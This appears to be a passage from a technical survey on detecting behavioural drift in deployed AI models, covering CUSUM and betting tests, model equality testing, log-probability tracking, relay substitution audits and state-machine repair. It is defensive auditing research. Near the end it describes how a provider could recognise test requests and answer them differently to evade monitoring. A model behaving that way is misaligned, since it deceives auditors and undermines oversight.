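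A window average treats behaviour within the window as roughly constant. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets to avoid this simplification. A wavelet transform rewrites a record as an overall average plus differences between neighbouring stretches, from long ones to short ones. The method sets small differences to zero, because they are assumed to be noise, and shrinks the rest. It then rebuilds the record and takes the latest value as the estimate.

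With the simplest wavelets, Baby and colleagues' method has a guarantee similar to Mazzetto and Upfal's. More elaborate wavelets can describe a smooth trend with a few numbers, so the method can learn from older data that a window would have to discard. These wavelets gave smaller errors in their experiments, but there is no proof that wavelets in general will do at least as well as the simplest ones.

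When drift repeats in a cycle, an observer who wants to know average behaviour needs a longer window. Suppose two assistants' refusal rates rise and fall over each week, and the observer wants to know which refuses less overall. A two-day window could give different answers on Sunday and Wednesday, while a window of several weeks averages out the cycle. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) gives a way to find a suitable window without knowing the length of the cycle. The method runs several windows side by side and selects one after its data have favoured the same option as the longest window's data for long enough. The user still needs a rough upper limit on the cycle's length, because the longest window must be long enough for the cycle.

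All these methods attribute a change in scores to the system being tested. But when another language model does the grading, the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly regrading a fixed set of old outputs that people have already labelled. Since these outputs stay the same, a change in how closely the grades match the human labels must come from the grader. Without such a check, an adaptive window might discard good data because the grader's provider had updated its model.

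### Monitors that know how behaviour changes

Old observations stay useful if the observer knows how much behaviour has changed since each one. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to track a changing measure of fairness while a system is in use. In its main example, a bank lends to two groups, and the measure is the difference between the groups' average credit scores. If a person in a group of N repays a loan, that person's score rises by 1 and the group's average by 1/N. A default lowers the average by the same amount.

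They explain the method with a coin whose chance of landing heads shifts by a known amount after each toss. The monitor subtracts the shifts so far from each result, so that all the results become estimates of the coin's original chance. It averages them and adds the total shift back:

current estimate = average of (result − earlier shifts) + total shift

Suppose a coin's chance of heads rises by 0.01 after heads and falls by 0.01 after tails, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and each result is corrected by subtracting the change in the chance since the first toss. The corrected results are 1, 0.99 and −0.02, which average 0.657. The chance had risen by 0.02 before the third toss, so the estimate for that toss is 0.677.

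Because every toss remains useful, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the 95% margin is about 1.4 percentage points, however far the coin has drifted. The method also works when results depend on earlier ones, as in a system that reacts to its own history.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the lending monitor on simulated banks with two different policies. The monitor's estimates followed the true difference between the groups, and each update took about 3 microseconds. Over time, a bank that maximised only its own reward produced a smaller gap in credit scores than one that tried to give eligible people in both groups equal chances of a loan. Checking individual decisions at the start would not have revealed this.

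The monitor needs information about how each event changes the average, but not about the bank's policy. An event's effect is easy to know when the rule is "repayment adds one point". But nobody outside an AI company knows how much a given conversation will change an assistant's refusal rate, and the company may not know either.

Approximate knowledge of the drift would still help. If an observer's correction is wrong by an average of c per observation, always in the same direction, an estimate from a window of length t lags by about ct/2, compared with Δt/2 without the correction. An observer who could predict seven eighths of the drift could use a window four times as long and halve the error.

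Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that monitoring requires some assumption about how the system changes. Their example is a coin that may change from always tails to always heads at any toss, like the earlier machine that might switch its answer from A to B. They list assumptions that make monitoring possible, including that the coin never changes, that it shifts by known amounts, or that the system switches at random between several coins.

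Suppose a system tosses one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and rarely switches between them. While the first coin is in use, an observer who assumes a single fixed coin will become confident that the system favours heads, although the long-run average is 50%. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting coin has little effect on which coin is in use. For a mixing time of τ, the margin of error is 3√τ times as wide as the formula for a fixed coin gives. If τ is 100, the observer needs 900 times as many tosses for the same margin.

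Cano and colleagues also distinguish between a margin that is reliable at one chosen time and a margin that is reliable at all times. A monitor that runs forever with a 5% chance of error at each step will almost certainly be wrong at some point. After 1,000 tosses of a fixed coin, the 95% margin is 4.3 percentage points at one chosen time, but 9.4 if the monitor must be right at every step. Someone who watches a dashboard all year and acts whenever it crosses a limit needs the wider margin.

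### One instance or many?

When copies of a system learn from different users, more tests on one copy reveal little about the others. Suppose the failure rates of a company's assistants average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between instances. If an observer tests k randomly chosen instances n times each, the variance of the estimated average is:

0.05²/k + 0.0875/(kn)

The first term comes from differences between instances and the second from chance variation in the test results. 0.0875 is the average of p(1 − p) across instances. With 1,000 tests on a single instance, the standard error is 5.1 points, nearly all of it from the first term. With 10 tests on each of 100 instances, it is 1.1 points. Running 1,000 tests on one instance gives about the same precision as running one test on each of 35 instances.

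Testing many instances also helps an observer follow drift, because it provides enough results in a short time to reduce the need for old ones. *A Method for the Time-Frequency Analysis of High-Order Interactions* (2025) found this for simulated networks of interacting signals. With very many parallel recordings, the analyst could set the forgetting factor very low and still follow rapid changes accurately. For AI systems, testing many instances gives an up-to-date average, but an individual instance may be drifting in a different direction.

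How to weight instances in an average depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose a tenth of the instances handle half of all requests and fail on 20% of them, while the other instances fail on about 9%. The average instance then fails on about 10% of its requests, but about 14% of all requests fail. An observer who wants to know how many failures users experience should weight each instance by the number of requests it handles.

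An average can also hide instances that are much worse than the rest. Suppose 99% of instances fail 9.5% of the time and the remaining 1% fail 60% of the time. The average is still 10% and the standard deviation still 5 points. A random sample of 100 instances has a 37% chance of missing all the bad ones, and the observer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Kongsilp's five shopping agents differed even more. Three collapsed, and none of the five scored near their average, which was below 25.

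A bad instance in the sample will usually stand out after ten tests, because it will typically fail about six of them. But an instance can also have the worst result by chance. If all 100 instances had a true failure rate of 10%, at least one of them would probably still fail four or more of its ten tests. The observer should run fresh tests on the worst-looking instances before concluding that they are different.

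Statisticians often reduce the effect of luck by moving each instance's result towards the average. The weight on the instance's own result is the variance between instances divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance, the same formula as the Kalman gain. With ten tests, this weight is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.00875), or 22%, so an instance that failed six of ten tests would have an estimated failure rate of 21%. This reduces the total error across instances, but it would make an instance that really fails 60% of the time look far safer than it is.

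## How can an outside observer notice that behaviour has changed?

An observer who re-estimates a refusal rate every month will get a slightly different number each time, even if the assistant never changes. A change detector is a procedure for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. It will sometimes raise a false alarm, and an observer who makes it less sensitive to avoid this will miss more real changes or notice them later.

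### Comparing two dates

Suppose the pharmacy observer sends 80 dose questions in March and another 80 in June, and the assistant refuses 56 in March (70%) and 44 in June (55%). A two-sample test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, which is called the null hypothesis. If that is true, any of the 100 refusals could just as well have come from either month. So the observer pools all 160 results, randomly splits them into two groups of 80, and records the difference between the groups' refusal rates, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the rates differ by at least 15 percentage points, the difference between March and June. Here it is about 7%.

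Researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they claim a change, so this observer would not report one. But the result is poor evidence that the assistant stayed the same. If the true refusal rate had fallen from 70% to 55%, a test of this size would miss the drop more than half the time. With 200 questions on each date, the test's power, or its chance of detecting a real change, would be about 85%.

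The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single planned comparison, so an observer who runs a separate test every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### CUSUM

The classic method for detecting change in results that arrive one at a time is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The older Shewhart chart compares only the latest result or batch with a fixed limit, so it ignores the information in earlier results (Xie, Zou and colleagues, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021). CUSUM accumulates that information, which helps most when the change is small.

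Suppose an assistant fails 5% of its tests, and an observer wants to know if the rate jumps to 8%. Each result gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability at 8% divided by its probability at 5%:

failure: ln(0.08/0.05) = +0.470

pass: ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032

The observer keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

W ← max(0, W + score)

Each failure raises the running score W by about as much as 15 passes lower it. At a failure rate of 5%, there are on average 19 passes per failure, so W keeps returning to zero. At 8%, there are fewer than 12, so W climbs. The observer raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

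A higher threshold means fewer false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that, with a threshold of b, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e^b. To allow no more than one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average, the observer can therefore set b to ln(10,000), or about 9.21.

The detection delay depends on how fast W climbs after the jump. Its average gain per observation is then:

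0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 = 0.0081

This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates, which measures how much one observation helps to tell them apart. Dividing the threshold by it gives the first-order delay, ln(10,000)/0.0081, or about 1,140 observations. By the same formula, a detector designed for a jump to 20% would need about 66.

"First-order" means that the formula becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare. Both figures here are cautious. With a threshold of 9.21, false alarms are actually more than a million observations apart on average. An observer who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations could lower the threshold to about 4, cutting the delay to roughly 400 observations.

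*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, to first order, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same rate of false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. But these proofs assume that the observer knows the failure rate before and after the change. With the scores above, W climbs on average only if the failure rate exceeds 6.4%, so a rise from 5% to 6% could go unnoticed for a very long time.

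### Tests by betting

Testing by betting lets an observer look at the results every day and stop as soon as they are convincing. The observer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Any bet is allowed as long as the stake would not grow on average if the hypothesis were true.

For the assistant with a 5% failure rate, one suitable bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each failure and by 0.968 after each pass. While the failure rate stays at 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1. If the failure rate rises to 8%, the stake tends to grow, and the observer raises an alarm when it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality (1939), a stake that does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit on false alarms holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone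 checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this method to monitoring a predictive model.

With these multipliers, the logarithm of the stake is CUSUM's running total without the floor at zero. If the failure rate is 8% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 370 results. But if the rate is 5% for the first 1,000 results and then rises to 8%, the stake first shrinks to about a thousandth, and recovering from that takes roughly 860 extra results. CUSUM avoids this delay by in effect resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower, but this means it will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians have developed compromises called e-detectors, which combine bets started at different times. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) reviews this work.

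### Model Equality Testing

Replies from a language model are harder to compare than passes and failures, because two replies to the same prompt rarely match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solve this by measuring how similar the replies are. They collect replies to the same prompts from a reference and from the endpoint they want to test. The reference can be a model that they run themselves from published weights, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to a prompt, they count the positions at which both replies have the same token. They then calculate:

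distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

Each term is an average over pairs of replies. If nothing has changed, replies are as similar between the two sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. This distance is a version of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy. Shuffling the replies between the two sets gives a p-value, as it did for the refusals.

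With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or altered to put a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Fine-tuning on computer code was detectable even though the test had the models continue Wikipedia articles, so an observer may be able to notice a change without knowing in advance which behaviour it will affect.

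Audits of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 flagged 11 as different from the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the published Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

The test's power varies widely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that its power to detect compression in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than guessing.

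### Log-probability tracking

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The token alone reveals little about those probabilities, so Gao and colleagues need hundreds of replies. Some providers also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor 189 endpoints.

Even an unchanged model returns slightly different log-probabilities each time, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other people's and may send it to a different machine. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat their one-letter request, average each token's log-probability over the repeats, and calculate:

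S = average over tokens of |old mean − new mean|

They again obtain a p-value by shuffling the responses between the two dates.

They built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find out how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, made by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

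| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra benchmark in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing required half the weights to be deleted.

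All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. A system that learns through small LoRA updates could therefore change for some time before these methods detected it.

The method also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models if they were made through the gateway OpenRouter, but not if they were made through its own API.

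### B3IT and nearly tied answers

In later work, Chauvin and colleagues achieved similar sensitivity using only the text of the reply. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

A model gives each token a score z and draws it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where the temperature T controls how random the replies are. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small change in the model raises the score of one by 0.01.

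| Temperature | Share of that token before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

An observer would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice the change at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001. A low temperature helps only when tokens are tied for most likely. If one token is clearly more likely than the rest, the model outputs it every time, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change in the weights if there is a tie, and falls to zero if there isn't.

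Exact ties are common in practice, probably because computers round numbers and scores vary slightly from one run to the next, although in theory they should almost never occur. To find ties, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that receive more than one answer. They then collect 50 replies to each chosen prompt as a reference. If one of the tied answers no longer appears in later checks, the model may have changed.

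This would be unreliable with one prompt and three new replies, because an unchanged tie gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. B3IT therefore averages the differences over five prompts. If all five ties are unchanged, every one of them gives three identical replies about 0.1% of the time.

On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest method that also used only text, Model Equality Testing at zero temperature, reached 0.88 for $67. After a single fine-tuning step, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87.

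Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. The share rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included models that write out their reasoning first. Two endpoints hid that reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so the observer may have to search for new ones after a change. A system that learns continually would keep breaking the ties the observer had found.

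### Fingerprints and relay audits

Leshin and colleagues avoid repeated searches by sending every endpoint the same prompts. Their monitor makes 800 short requests, converts the replies into vectors and stores them as a fingerprint of the endpoint. It compares each new fingerprint with a baseline and combines the resulting p-values in a betting test. The monitor raised an alarm at the next fingerprint when they changed the model, its version, its software or its compression, but took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

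Several tests from 2026 examine relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by secretly supplying a cheaper model. An auditor wants to catch this without accusing an honest relay that only uses different settings, so these tests have to separate important changes from harmless ones.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a relay has substituted another model for the reference model by asking about facts at the edge of the reference model's knowledge. The reference model tends to give the same answer every time, even when it is wrong, while other models often give a different one. In trials, the reference model repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time, and other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. Before an audit, the test measures how often the reference model's answers vary. It raises an alarm only if the relay's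 answers differ from the reference answers significantly more often than a cautious upper limit on that rate. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a cheaper method. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. For each of the 240 pairs of models they tried, five questions sent 50 times each gave, on average, clear evidence that one model had been substituted for the other. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, at between $0.003 and $0.048.

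However, harmless settings also affect these favourites. When Miao and colleagues kept the same DeepSeek model but told it, for example, to answer in lower case, the test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time.

To detect a substitute model, *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in advance. The auditor runs the claimed model and measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from that model. A different setting usually makes the whole batch a little more or less surprising, so the auditor adjusts the assumed temperature to cancel that shift. A substitute model also produces a few replies that remain very surprising after this adjustment, and the auditor counts those.

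*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, its power to detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Making Model Equality Testing tolerate the same configurations reduced its power against the main substitutes to zero. *API-TAIL* also had no power in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer.

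A test that ignores harmless variation may also miss changes caused by learning. An assistant that learns by storing notes keeps the same weights and will probably recall the same obscure facts, so a test based on those facts could miss that the notes have made it refuse fewer requests. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools agents choose in given situations, which is closer to the work they do. It told apart all 630 pairs of model versions in its experiments, and small changes to the prompt rarely altered the choice of tool.

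### After an alarm

When B3IT raises an alarm, the observer knows only that the first token after a few unusual prompts has changed. The same alarm could occur if the assistant had begun giving dangerous medical advice or if the provider had just started using new chips.

The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a coding benchmark. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one endpoint wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

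An observer can sometimes narrow down the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues keep fingerprints of many known models and look for the one that best fits the new replies. In simulations with ten replies per question, they identified the substitute model 99.9% of the time. But this works only if the collection includes the model now producing the replies, and it will not include a state that an assistant has reached by learning from its own users.

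Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap trigger for a fuller investigation. After an alarm, the pharmacy observer would send the dose questions again and compare the refusal rates. The observer can then run expensive tests sparingly, but still needs to run some on a schedule because the trigger can miss changes.

### Changes that detectors miss

A detector that compares only recent periods can miss slow drift. Chauvin and colleagues' rule for commercial endpoints, for example, compares each day's readings with the previous day's and raises an alarm only when S exceeds 1.0. Suppose the log-probability of every tracked token fell by 0.02 a day. S would stay near 0.02 and never trigger the alarm, although after a year each token would be about 1,500 times less likely. Comparing each day's readings with a fixed baseline solves this, because the difference keeps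 growing.

A detector can also miss a change that affects only inputs the observer does not send. If an assistant now behaves differently on one request in a thousand, an observer who sends 200 random requests has an 82% chance of missing the change. Fine-tuning usually alters many weights and so also affects responses to unrelated prompts, but a stored memory may affect only related ones. The observer can detect learning from stored memories only by sending requests through an account whose memory has been in use.

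Finally, a provider can treat test requests differently. It can easily recognise a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour, and could answer from a stored copy or an old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that look like ordinary requests, but acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee against a relay that recognises every question.

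### Testing against a tolerance

A detector that can detect a single training step will always fire on a system that never stops training. If an observer used one on Cursor's Composer, the alarms would only confirm that the model keeps training, which Cursor has already announced. The null hypothesis of no change is false from the start, so a sensitive test will reject it once it has enough data.

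It is more useful to test whether the behaviour has changed by more than a stated tolerance. Suppose an assistant had a failure rate of 5% when a hospital approved it, and the hospital can accept a rise of up to 3 percentage points. The null hypothesis is then that the failure rate is at most 8%. The table gives the approximate number of tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table treats the original 5% as exactly known.

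| True failure rate now | Tests needed to show it is above 5% | Tests needed to show it is above 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 380 | Within tolerance |
| 9% | 220 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 150 | 1,200 |
| 15% | 45 | 115 |

The tolerance makes little practical difference when the assistant has become much worse, but it means borderline cases need many more tests. Halving the distance between the true rate and the limit takes about four times as many.

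The hospital can also run this as a betting test, multiplying the stake by 1.25 after each failure and by 0.978 after each pass. The average multiplier is at most 1 for any failure rate up to 8%, so the assistant can keep learning during the test, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% as long as the failure rate never exceeds 8%. At a failure rate of 10%, the stake would typically reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 1,200 tests.

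Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, extend this idea to behaviour that needs more than a pass or a fail. They send each prompt to both the original model and the current one and score the replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier rounds which scores have become more or less common. If the original model's reply scores b and the current model's scores b′, the stake changes by a factor of:

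(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance, and the distance between the two models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. Because of the division by e^ε, the stake can grow on average only if the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

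A reasonable ε is hard to choose in the abstract, so Richter and colleagues measured the effect of changes that most people would accept. Different sampling settings moved a Llama 3 model's toxicity scores by 0.0038, which they used as a strict tolerance. They fine-tuned the model on five groups of tasks that were not meant to make it toxic. With 4,000 samples per test, they detected all five changes every time. The version that had changed most was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

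The test detected a change less often when the tolerance was close to the model's true distance, as it should. In two cases where the distance was within the tolerance, 3 of 24 tests still raised an alarm. That is more than the intended 5%, but it could be chance, and the distances were estimates. Detecting a big change took far fewer samples. In a translation test, about 100 samples were enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator, with the tolerance set to the effect of adding examples to the prompt.

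Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which does not yet exist for deception. Finally, it needs the original model, or enough of its scored replies, for comparison, so an outside observer would have to collect replies before the system changed.

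The observer also has to keep the baseline fixed. Leshin and colleagues' monitor sets a new baseline after each alarm, which is sensible for logging separate events. But if the hospital always measured its 3-point tolerance from the latest accepted failure rate, the rate could rise from 5% to 8%, then to 11% and 14%, without exceeding the tolerance.

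## Can an outdated model be repaired instead of rebuilt?

Building a detailed behavioural model takes far more work than estimating a failure rate. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) note in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* that learning a state machine with 31 states and 22 possible inputs can take several million inputs. If the system then changes in one respect, most of the learned model is probably still accurate, and the observer would like to keep that part. Researchers have worked on reusing models mainly for software such as network protocols, which behave much more regularly than a chat assistant.

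### Learning a state machine by asking questions

In active automata learning, the observer chooses the inputs and builds a state machine from the system's outputs. The classic algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, relies on two kinds of query. In an output query, the observer resets the system, sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. In an equivalence query, the observer asks whether a proposed machine behaves exactly like the system. If it does not, the observer receives a counterexample, an input sequence for which the machine and the system produce different outputs.

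Nobody outside the system can answer an equivalence query directly, so in practice the observer tests the proposed machine and looks for a counterexample, which is slow. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2006) describes a standard method whose running time grows in proportion to k^(n−m+1), where k is the number of possible inputs, m the number of states in the proposed machine and n the largest number the system might have. With ten inputs, each extra state the observer allows for makes the search about ten times as long.

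Suppose a simplified pharmacy assistant answers dose questions only after a user has claimed twice to be a nurse. It always gives the same reply to the same message in the same state, and every conversation starts in the same initial state. D stands for a dose question and C for a claim to be a nurse.

| State | Reply to D | State after D | Reply to C | State after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Refuse | No claim | Acknowledge | One claim |
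| One claim | Refuse | One claim | Acknowledge | Two claims |
| Two claims | Answer | Two claims | Acknowledge | Two claims |

The observer sends D in one conversation and C in another, and a one-state machine fits both replies. Further testing eventually finds that CCD ends in an answer, where the one-state machine predicts a refusal. This counterexample shows both missing states. The state after CC differs from the starting state because the assistant now answers D. The state after a single C also differs from the starting state because, although the assistant still refuses D, sending CD next ends in an answer instead of the refusal it gets at the start.

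C and CC are access sequences, which lead to particular states, and D and CD are separating sequences, which distinguish states from one another. The observer also has to find out where each message leads from each state. Six conversations are enough for all of this.

Now suppose the provider changes one transition, so that the assistant goes back to "No claim" after answering a dose question.

| Conversation | Last reply before the change | Last reply after the change |
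|---|---|---|
| DD | Refuse | Refuse |
| DCD | Refuse | Refuse |
| CDD | Refuse | Refuse |
| CDCD | Answer | Answer |
| CCCD | Answer | Answer |
| CCDD | Answer | Refuse |

Five of the six records are still valid, as are the first three replies of the sixth, CCDD. CDCD and CCCD also pass through the changed transition, but only with their last message, so their replies do not reveal the change. One more conversation, CCDCD, ends in a refusal, which identifies the new destination as "No claim".

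The observer cannot know which records are still correct without rechecking them, so repair saves little work in an example this small. Its main benefit is that the observer does not have to search for the counterexample CCD again. In a machine with dozens of states, finding such counterexamples again can take most of the effort.

### Starting from the old model

In 2002, Groce and colleagues first presented a way to use an inaccurate model for model checking, which is an automatic search for ways a machine could break a stated rule. Their method searches the old model for a violation and then tries the same inputs on the real system. If the system also breaks the rule, the observer has found a real fault despite the outdated model. If it does not, the inputs are a counterexample that shows where the model is wrong, and learning resumes from there.

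If the search finds no violation, the observer can conclude nothing about the system. An old model is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none.

When learning resumes, the algorithm starts by running the old model's access and separating sequences on the current system. Groce and colleagues prove that if the old model is still correct, its access sequences are enough to recover it without the slow search for counterexamples. The observer would still need that search to be confident that nothing had changed.

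*Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva, 2022) uses a classification tree to store what the observer has learned. In the pharmacy example, the test at the top of the tree is whether the assistant answers D. If it does, it is in the state "Two claims". If it refuses, the next test is whether it answers CD, where an answer means "One claim" and a refusal means "No claim". To find out which state a conversation leads to, the observer repeats it, adds these test messages and follows the matching branches down the tree.

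After a change, the algorithm puts each state's access sequence through the tree and removes the state if the sequence no longer leads to it. All three pharmacy states pass this check, and the algorithm finds the altered transition when it recomputes the transitions. If the provider had instead made the assistant refuse every dose question, C and CC would both lead to "No claim", and the algorithm would remove the other two states. After this check, the algorithm continues learning as usual, adding a state whenever a counterexample requires one.

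Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva tested this on randomly generated machines in two benchmarks, running each 300 times. One benchmark made several random changes to the machine, such as adding a state and redirecting a transition. The other added a three-state feature. In both, the system changed after 10,000 queries, and the algorithm was told when the change happened.

On larger machines, the tree method needed 25–30% fewer queries to learn the changed system than Partial Dynamic L*, the best earlier repair method. It also needed fewer queries than learning from scratch, even on small machines where the changes affected a large part of the system. Progress sometimes stalled just after the change, because a nearly correct model differs from the system on few inputs and random testing takes longer to find one of them.

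The main restriction is that the algorithm requires the time of the change. Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva acknowledge that it would not work for a true black box, where the observer cannot know when the change happened. A change alarm could supply an approximate time, but answers to any queries made between the change and the alarm would be mixed with answers from the old version.

### When an old model misleads

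The tree method reaches each state by the route that used to lead there. If the provider adds a new opening step to every conversation, the old routes may all lead somewhere else, even if the rest of the assistant hasn't changed.

Kruger and colleagues address this with state matching, which compares states by how they respond instead of how the observer reached them. If a state in the new system has so far responded like a state in the old model, the algorithm tries the separating sequences that worked for that old state. Exact matches are rare after a change, so the full algorithm also accepts the old state that agrees with the most observed outputs.

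They altered six models of real protocols in 14 ways and ran each test 30 times. Learning everything from scratch took 1,136 million inputs in total, while their algorithm took 228 million, 80% fewer. For one type of alteration, it reduced the inputs needed from 101.7 million to 1.2 million.

The same experiments show that repairing a model can take more inputs than rebuilding it. For one type of alteration, the tree method needed 374 million inputs, while the corresponding algorithm without an old model needed 244 million. Kruger and colleagues' full algorithm needed 141 million in this case, but a simpler version that accepted only exact matches needed 37 million. The full algorithm's approximate matches had paired states from a new part of the machine with old states that were merely similar. Kruger and colleagues suggest ignoring weak matches, but do not yet know how strong a match should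 be.

Using several old models can help. In three tests, the new machine combined the original machine with an altered copy of it, and the algorithm started with old models of one, both or neither. The table gives the total inputs in millions.

| New machine | No old model | Original only | Altered copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination 1 | 100.1 | 68.1 | 96.3 | 25.7 |
| Combination 2 | 313.9 | 141.1 | 263.0 | 35.3 |
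| Combination 3 | 234.9 | 7.2 | 212.1 | 3.2 |

These tests are biased towards using both models, since the new machine contains parts of each. But Kruger and colleagues got a similar result with independently written implementations of a security protocol. Using all the other implementations as old models usually worked about as well as using the single best one, which an observer would not know in advance. Someone who had modelled several customers' copies of an assistant could likewise start from all of those models when modelling the next copy.

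*Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) uses the same algorithm for fingerprinting, which means identifying the software inside a black box by its behaviour. It also makes clear that when testing replaces a perfect answer to the equivalence query, the model is guaranteed to match the system only on the input sequences that the observer has tried.

### Repair without notice of a change

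Most learning algorithms fail if the same inputs produce two different outputs, because no deterministic machine can produce both. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that uses such contradictions to update its records. It records every observation in a separate store, arranged as a tree in which conversations with the same opening share a branch. When a new reply contradicts a stored one, the framework keeps the newer reply and deletes everything recorded after the old one. It then restarts the learning algorithm, which can rebuild its machine from the remaining records without repeating those conversations.

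In the pharmacy example, a refusal at the end of CCDD would replace the old answer, and the other five conversations would stay in the store. The observer would not need to know that the provider had released an update.

The framework's main result concerns noise, not changes in the system. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues simulated 36 real systems with 4 to 66 states and randomly corrupted some inputs or outputs. The framework learned the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the conventional approach of repeating each query and taking a majority vote.

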